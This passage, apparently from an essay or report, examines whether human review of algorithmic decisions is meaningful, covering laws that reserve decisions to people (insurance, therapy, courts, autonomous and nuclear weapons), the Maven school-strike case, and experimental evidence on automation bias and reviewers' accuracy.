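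Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people. Reviewers learn from colleagues what an unusual case looks like. They need contact with developers, who can explain the system and fix recurring faults, and with the people their decisions affect. For example, a recruiter who keeps seeing software score foreign degrees too low can correct each score, but only the developer can fix the software.

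Banks also warns that AI can weaken these relationships, because a confident-looking score may discourage professionals from asking a colleague for advice. As evidence, Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than humans did. That finding is relevant to a recruiter who discusses candidates with a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about software that only displays a score. The broader claim about professional isolation is plausible, but Banks offers it as a theory and does not test it on reviewers.

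### Blame without control

A badly designed review can also harm the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people near an automated system will be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

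The recruiter who signs two thousand rejections in an afternoon is in this position. If the software turns out to discriminate, her name is on every decision. The record-keeping the ICO recommends could make things worse for her if it documents her approval but not the target her manager set. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she is not morally responsible for errors she had no real chance to discover.

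Silva Urdaneta makes the corresponding legal point that the person who signs a decision did not necessarily control it. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog, a court would have to find out who controlled the technical, organisational and decisional conditions that mattered. That could be the manager who set the target, or the vendor if it concealed a known fault. But a reviewer's lack of control does not automatically make the employer or the vendor liable.

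Poor oversight alone does not establish liability, because the claimant must also show that it caused the harm. A rejected job applicant might be unable to prove that a careful recruiter would have hired her. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for losing an opportunity when they cannot prove that they would have succeeded. Without a doctrine like this, the applicant could easily receive no compensation, even if everyone agreed that the review was a sham.

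### Three hundred files in a day

Suppose a delivery company's software flags 300 couriers a day for possible fraud, and one employee decides which accounts to suspend. If she works 7.5 hours without breaks, she has 90 seconds per file. Reading a file properly, including its delivery records and messages, takes six minutes.

She has causal power because she can clear any courier and the software cannot reverse her decision. This also gives her the authority that the ICO and Silva Urdaneta require. Her power to investigate is much weaker, because a ten-minute call to a courier takes the time she has for nearly seven files.

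Her access to the facts depends on the case. Ninety seconds may be enough to see that the software has confused two couriers with the same name, but not to work out whether a series of cancelled deliveries was fraud or a broken phone. In the harder cases, she lacks epistemic access and cannot take all the relevant data into account. More training would help her understand the software but not give her time to read the messages.

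The reviewer's self-control becomes doubtful later in the day, because few people could give the 280th file the attention they gave the tenth. Her intentions may also suffer if the company demands a five-minute written explanation whenever she clears a courier, because disagreeing with the software would then take longer than reviewing three files. She could care about fairness and still begin to approve doubtful suspensions to meet her target.

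The process fails the tracking condition for the courier with the broken phone because nobody learns the reason for the cancellations. A wrongful suspension can be traced at least partly to the manager who set the target of 300 files, if the manager understood the target's effects. Holding the reviewer alone responsible for it would be unfair.

Some of her reviews could still be meaningful even if the average is 90 seconds. If 240 alerts are obvious mistakes that she can dismiss in 30 seconds each, they take two hours, which leaves five and a half minutes for each of the other 60, close to the six minutes she needs. A regulator would have to look at how she divides her time, and then test whether she catches errors, before deciding that her involvement was adequate.

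If all 300 files need a full reading, the work takes 30 hours and the company needs four reviewers. If the company decides that this is too expensive, in Britain it would have to treat the suspensions as solely automated decisions and give the couriers the safeguards in Article 22C.

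## Decisions that the law reserves to people

Lawmakers reserve a small group of decisions for people, however good the machine is. Automating a reserved decision is unlawful even if the affected person consents or can appeal. The delivery company's suspensions are not reserved, so it can choose between hiring more reviewers and openly automating them.

In its strongest form, the principle requires people to make the decision even when the results are worse. Suppose software wrongly jails 5 of every 100 defendants awaiting trial, and judges wrongly jail 8. Keeping the decision with judges then means wrongly jailing three more people in every hundred, and supporters of the principle have to justify that.

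### Arguments for a human decision

One argument for reserving decisions to people concerns dignity. Solove and Matsumi (2024) write that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automation favours what is easy to quantify, which can change the nature of the decision. A parole board might ask whether a prisoner has changed, while software trained on arrest records can only estimate the chance of another arrest.

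Part of this is a claim about what machines can do, which better machines could make false. They would not refute the other part, that a person should not be condemned by something that cannot recognise them as a person. That idea is most convincing for punishment, because punishment expresses blame. It is less convincing for calculating income tax, since few people feel insulted when a computer does that.

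Another argument rests on the duty to hear someone out before deciding against them. The courier with the broken phone knows something that is not in the file, so listening to her improves accuracy. A language model can read her explanation and take it into account, but people also want to address somebody who can be persuaded and who has to answer for the result. The argument supports a human decision where almost everyone affected would have something to say, as in a child custody dispute. For routine decisions, it supports only a right to reach a person on request.

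*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft, for example, could one day stand trial under the same law. On this view, "role-reversibility" makes judgment a form of self-rule, and the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. The paper considers role-reversibility one of the best reasons for keeping criminal juries.

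In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue for keeping some areas of human judgment even if machines became "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense". They add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Software could shorten some criminal sentences, but it would be applying a rule about leniency, whereas a merciful judge spares someone whose place they can imagine being in.

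*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, a human judge who could become a defendant has a reason not to support cruel rules. Software has no privileges to protect, so it may not need that restraint.

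This reply is strong if role-reversibility matters only as a safeguard against abuse, but it does not address the view that being judged by equals is valuable in itself. Role-reversibility also fits jurors, who come from the general public, better than well-paid judges, who are unlikely ever to face a charge of benefit fraud. And recruiters may apply for jobs themselves, so there must be some further reason to apply the argument to courts and not to hiring, most obviously the seriousness of criminal punishment.

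### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to a human decision. The grounds are accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and harmful side effects on others. People also make errors, give poor reasons and rely on generalisations, so a human decision does not reliably provide what the right is supposed to protect.

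Huq is also sceptical about letting individuals appeal to human reviewers. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that most objections to low grades come from wealthy parents, and that reviewers raise some grades that were correct. The invented figures below show how this could increase the number of errors.

| | Number of grades |
|---|---|
| Wrong grades given by the software, out of 1,000 | 50 |
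| Appeals against grades that were wrong | 10 |
| Wrong grades that reviewers correct | 8 |
| Appeals against grades that were right | 90 |
| Right grades that reviewers wrongly raise | 20 |
| Wrong grades after the appeals (50 − 8 + 20) | 62 |

Huq's alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which a person could enforce in court. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for every score *s*,

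*P*(outcome | score = *s*) = *s*

Among defendants with a score of 0.3, about 30% should then miss their court date. Huq also wants the right to cover due process, privacy and discrimination. Someone who invokes it would challenge the tool's overall performance, but could not demand that their own result be correct.

Calibration alone is a weak standard. If 30% of all defendants miss their court date, software that gives everyone a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the defendants who will appear from those who won't. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that, when two groups have different rates of the outcome, an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for both groups and also be equal across them on two common measures of error. A court enforcing Huq's right would have to choose between these definitions of fairness.

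Huq's approach works best where the same decision is made thousands of times and later events show whether it was right, as with loan defaults. It is close to the AI Act's method of testing products, and it would help people who never think of appealing. It works badly for decisions that later events can't check. Nothing that happens after a four-year prison sentence can show that the defendant deserved four years. Huq's objection therefore defeats the case for a general right to a human decision, but it still allows the law to reserve a short list of decisions to people.

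### Medicine, therapy and the courts

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software used by health insurers may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Software may still approve a request, so the law reserves to people only the decisions that could leave a patient without treatment.

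Insurers save money when they refuse to cover treatment, while clinicians have professional duties and can lose their licences. This justifies the law better than role-reversibility, which has little to do with it. However, a licence does not guarantee a careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that these reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

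Other states have since passed similar laws with different wording. Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars reviewers from using automated systems to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and to exercise "independent medical judgment". The Arizona wording deals more directly with the 1.2-second review, because it specifies what the doctor must do as well as who must decide.

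Illinois restricted AI in therapy in August 2025. A licensed therapist may not let AI "make independent therapeutic decisions", communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Reserving these decisions to therapists protects people from unqualified treatment, but it can also reduce their agency by taking a choice away from adults who would knowingly prefer software, perhaps because they cannot afford a therapist.

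Italy has the plainest wording on courts. Under Law 132 of 2025, decisions on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings are "always reserved" to the magistrate. In Virginia, a law in force since July 2025 requires the responsible official to make decisions in criminal cases, such as bail, sentencing and parole, and prohibits anyone from making one without "the involvement of a human decision-maker". The EU AI Act states that final decisions in court "must remain a human-driven activity", but only in its preamble, which creates no duty of its own.

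None of these court rules requires a minimum amount of attention from the judge. A judge may read an AI-generated risk score before setting bail and follow it every time. France's 1978 rule on automated profiles went further by limiting what the judge could rely on.

### Two standards for weapons

The case for reserving a decision to people is strongest when a mistake can kill someone. The British government had assured Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, the group that coined "meaningful human control", replied that the assurance meant little unless the control was meaningful, and called for such control over each attack. It later explained that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control.

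The United States uses a looser standard. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Officials interpret "appropriate" according to the weapon and the situation.

A warship's missile defence system shows the difference. Once the crew switches it on, it fires at incoming missiles by itself because nobody could react in time. The commander's decision to activate it can be enough to meet the American standard. The system may not meet Article 36's original demand, because it is doubtful whether anyone controls each attack. The American standard is more practical for such defensive systems, but it sets no minimum, so outsiders have little basis for saying that a particular weapon falls short.

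### The UN talks

Countries have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that makes decisions by consensus. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft of 18 December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that draft, states should:

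- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself; and
- have a person assess the legal obligations, in particular those concerning the effects of selecting and attacking targets.

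These measures control a mission as a whole and do not require a person to approve each attack. The draft also says that a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. The ICO's draft guidance leans toward the opposite view for fixed rules, such as the employer's requirement of a driving licence. In both cases, the question is whether choosing a category in advance counts as deciding about everyone who later falls into it.

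The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death without a human operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the word "capable" could extend the description to parts of a large sensor network merely because they might contribute to an attack.

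According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the report. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer mentions ethical considerations, design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These deletions removed much of the detail about what control would involve. In its August comments on the draft, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, had linked predictability and the related requirements to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot tell whether an attack would be lawful.

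The main phrase also changed, to "control and human judgment". In this order, "human" may not apply to "control", which could then be technical. The countries agreed on the phrase but disagreed about what it requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey declared that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia said that states should decide the forms of control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript.

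On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they instead gave the experts another two years (2027 and 2028) to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a binding protocol, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the consensus rule allows any country to block an agreement.

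Opponents of a treaty argue that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and Russia adds that these weapons could reduce harm. Russia's claim resembles Huq's argument about accuracy, but it is much harder to test in war. Armies often cannot or do not establish whom they killed, so nobody can reliably calculate a weapon's error rate.

### Nuclear launch

Nuclear-armed states have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons, but most of these promises are political statements. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The following month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

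The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had made a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The word "informing" matters because a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning. If software wrongly reports an attack and nobody checks the report, a human still decides whether to launch, but based on false information.

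The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a role of this kind. On 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and he correctly judged the report a false alarm. Petrov had no power to launch anything, but his judgment mattered because he checked the information before it reached the people who did.

### The Maven case

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Because people decide whether to strike, this use of Maven does not fit the usual idea of an autonomous weapon, and a ban on such weapons would probably not affect it.

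On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. The lowest reported death toll is about 150, including at least 123 children. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record after the site changed.

Bloomberg, citing officials involved, reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays that the investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. The article's headline goes further than these findings, since AI was one of four factors. Newsweek's *How Trump's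 Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If the record was wrong before Maven processed it, the software may have worked as designed, but officers could still have relied on it too much. Maven reportedly also ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

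An officer with full authority to reject a target may still lack the information to do so. Checking the target against the same outdated record would only have repeated the mistake, while a recent photograph or a call to someone who knew the town might have revealed the school. Similarly, a California manager can nominally corroborate a dismissal by rereading the scan logs that prompted it, which would repeat any error in them.

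The pace of the campaign also raises doubts. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war, so people could have had longer than that to consider each target.

The public record does not show whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the officers who approved the strike saw, how long they had, or whether anyone could have stopped it. It is also unclear whether analysts working without Maven would have noticed the outdated record. Evidence from earlier campaigns gives little reason to assume the software makes targeting safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after its introduction. AI may not have caused that rise, because the United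 States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

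## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Laws that require human review assume that reviewers will notice when a machine is wrong. Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that lawmakers never checked this assumption. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies on human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials be free to depart from the machine's advice, or that their involvement be meaningful.

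Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and often cannot tell the two apart. Green also argues that the requirement lends legitimacy to flawed systems, because an agency can defend a doubtful tool by pointing to the person in charge of it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis* illustrates the second charge. The court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the vendor kept its formula secret. It required written warnings about the score's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence, but it had no evidence that judges could use such warnings to spot a bad score. Lawmakers still rely on human review as a safeguard. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*,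 Spatola (2026) writes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default answer in American rules on government AI.

### Following bad advice

Most of the research Green reviewed was about simple statistical scores. Newer experiments test his first criticism on systems more like those employers and hospitals use now.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job applicants for 16 occupations. The applicants' names and affiliations suggested that they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose all groups at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. The advice sometimes swayed even people who thought it was poor. No real jobs were at stake, so participants had less reason to be careful than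 a recruiter would.

Professional knowledge doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult diagnostic suggestions from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for the doctors who received sound suggestions. They were free to ignore the suggestions and use other sources. The trial was small, and because no group worked without AI, it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

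In one experiment, experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the result shows how radiologists react to advice and does not depend on how good AI was in 2023.

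### Rejecting good advice and absorbing bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment on professional reviewers discussed here, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, the Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it.

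Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

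The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair model still favoured Germans but showed no preference for women. Those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italians, even though they could choose differently and had been explicitly warned.

Yet the professionals often did not follow the models. When a model clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time, and those with advice earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored most of the useful information in the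 advice but still picked up some of its prejudice. A regulator who looked only at how often they disagreed with the model would have wrongly concluded that they were reviewing independently.

The experiment is a limited model of hiring because participants added up numbers rather than doing a real job. The researchers also did not check the models' accuracy on separate data, so the advice may have been less reliable than it appeared. But radiologists have shown a similar reluctance with a realistic task. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the AI alone was more accurate than most radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave those predictions too little weight.

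### Poland's job centres

Field evidence on officials comes from Poland, where job centres used a scoring tool from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. The tool used answers to 24 questions, eight taken from existing records and sixteen entered by a clerk during an interview. A hidden formula turned the answers into points and recommended a group, but the clerk made the final decision. People in the second group could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third could get very little.

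Clerks rarely used that power. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they overrode just under 1% of results. Later research found a higher rate, but still below 4%. Most clerks lacked the time to consider each result in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

The software also made agreement easier than disagreement. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) describes how the software recorded each override and made the clerk type a justification. A clerk who accepted the result had nothing to explain. The ministry also advised clerks to hide the questionnaire and its standard answers from the person they were interviewing, who could otherwise have pointed out a wrong answer.

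A low override rate does not show how many errors the clerks missed, because nobody had established which group was right for each person, and clerks therefore had little basis for finding errors. Under the law, help should suit people's needs, but the ministry adjusted the formula until it put about 60% of people in the second group and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. It did no statistical analysis of people's needs or their chances of finding work.

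The official figures also miss some of the clerks' influence. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks were reluctant to correct the tool openly but worked around it. For example, some entered answers that would make the software assign the group they wanted. This may have helped some unemployed people, but it also hid a human judgement inside an apparently automatic result, so nobody could review it.

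### Judges and risk scores

American judges disagree with software much more readily than the Polish clerks did. Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The law professor Megan Stevenson (2018) found that the change increased releases only slightly, and that judges drifted back towards their old habits within a few years. The economist Alex Albright found that when the tool rated defendants as moderate risks, judges were more likely to override its lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

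Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether judges in an American court system improve bail decisions when they override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic recent events.

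Risk-assessment software did less well in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where court staff showed a judge the software's assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that seeing the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. This is compatible with the finding about the 90%, because the courts, the tools and the definitions of error all differed. But nobody can assume an algorithm beats a judge without testing both in the court concerned.

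Some overrides that look like mistakes reflect aims other than predicting risk. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in criminal sentencing in Virginia and found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges went easier on young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risks partly because of their age. These decisions were poor if judged as predictions of reoffending. But many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a judge who acts on that belief is weighing blame, which the tool was never designed to measure.

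### When people and AI do worse together

Reviewers can therefore do damage both by agreeing and by disagreeing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone:

*g* = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

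A negative *g* means that adding the weaker partner made performance worse. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. People with AI did much better on average than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64, but they usually did not match the better of the two working alone. MIT Sloan quotes one of the researchers as saying that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

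Combining people with AI produced a gain when the people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The first two rows below are examples from the meta-analysis. The third is from a separate trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
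|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying bird species in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

People who are better at a task are probably better at judging when to trust the machine. Someone who spots fake reviews only 55% of the time has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI it describes is now out of date. AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, human reviewers now lower average accuracy on more tasks, unless they know something relevant that the machine does not.

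Average accuracy is an incomplete test of oversight because it usually counts all errors equally. A reviewer who changes five trivial decisions from right to wrong but prevents one wrongful arrest lowers the average and may still be worth having. Most of these experiments also asked people to find the best answer in every case, whereas many overseers only have to step in when something looks badly wrong.

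### Why reviewers miss errors

The most familiar cause is automation bias, which is partly a reasonable habit. If software is right in 99 of 100 cases, a recruiter who checks every score will find nearly all of her checks unnecessary. She learns to check less, and is then unprepared for the one case where the software is wrong. Seeing one foolish mistake can also make her distrust the software even when it is right.

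Workload makes both problems worse. Green told the Financial Times in February 2025, as quoted by the Ford School (2025), that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Some use AI to lighten the load. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. That is one incident, but employers could easily miss others like it because a machine-written review can look like a careful human one.

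Regular use of AI may also erode the skill that reviewers need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If skill loss was the cause, using the AI left doctors less able to find adenomas when the system fails.

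Incentives matter even when reviewers are skilled and have time. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the European experiment, participants saw their role as representing their employer. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. A recruiter who rejects a good applicant because of a bad score doesn't find out about the mistake, and so has little chance to improve.

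### Attempts to make review work better

Training is the remedy laws mention most often. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not protect doctors from planted errors, although untrained doctors might have done worse. A narrower exercise had some effect in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes.

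Explanations do not reliably help people catch an AI system's errors. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explaining a system's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across the 106 experiments they analysed. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in five experiments with 731 people, found that explanations did reduce reliance on wrong answers when they made checking much easier. For example, if a CV tool highlights the line that led it to judge a qualification missing, a recruiter can check that line in seconds, whereas a list of weighted factors may make the score look scientific without making it easier to check.

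Designers can also make reviewers stop and think. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. If an employer adds a 30-second delay to every file, recruiters may not use that time to review the file.

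Deciding first can also make reviewers less willing to accept correct advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI, and had some of them record a provisional answer before they saw the AI's. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The method makes reviewers more independent of the AI, which helps when the AI is unreliable but does harm when it is more accurate than they are.

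These experiments on explanations and forced thinking are several years old, and most participants were not officials with real caseloads. None shows that a remedy still works after six months of routine use. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. This would address the lack of feedback that the European professionals complained about, but the Lab's experiment did not test it.

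### Where people improve the result

Human judgement helps most when the person has relevant information that the machine lacks, as the best-performing bail judges did. In a case study of lending, HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, similarly considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer can ask why an applicant's income fell last year, which the machine's score doesn't take into account.

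An organisation can also use AI to direct people's attention. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, included about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. For the other half, AI first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk. In results published in 2025, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, against 5.0 in the other group, with 44% fewer readings. False alarms did not rise noticeably. The trial compared people using AI with people alone, so it does not show how the AI would have performed without them.

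Combining human and AI judgments can also improve accuracy without either reviewing the other's work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases, in which researchers combined diagnoses from medical professionals and five leading AI models. The mixed groups were the most accurate, especially on open-ended questions, because people and machines tended to make different mistakes. The researchers combined the diagnoses by computer afterwards, so no doctor had to decide whether to accept an AI suggestion, and automation bias could not arise. A hospital that wanted the same benefit would have to collect the doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's, and then decide how to settle disagreements.

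### A bad idea or bad design?

Supporters of human oversight can reply to Green that these failures count against particular arrangements, not the principle. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, gives this reply some support. It notes that earlier research concentrated on people's mental limitations, and identifies four other kinds of influence on oversight: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology. Green himself leaves open whether better design could make oversight work.

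The Polish case fits the reply. Clerks had little time, feared their supervisors and faced a secret formula with no defined right answer, so their failure is weak evidence about what well-supported clerks could do. The Swedish trial is stronger support, because skilled people working with AI produced better results in routine work. A minority of judges also beat the algorithm, which is direct evidence that some people can do the job.

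Other findings are harder to explain as bad design. Nobody threatened Wilson's participants with a reprimand for disagreeing. The Pakistani doctors had expertise, training, other sources and full authority over the diagnosis, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The European professionals even knew in advance that one model was discriminatory. A reviewer can therefore meet most of the usual legal conditions and still miss errors, so authority and training are poor evidence that oversight works.

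Green's first charge is too broad if it means that people can never oversee AI well, but it is a sound warning against assuming that they will. The second charge holds even if people can sometimes oversee AI well, because a law lends false legitimacy whenever it gives an organisation credit for having a reviewer, regardless of what the reviewer achieves.

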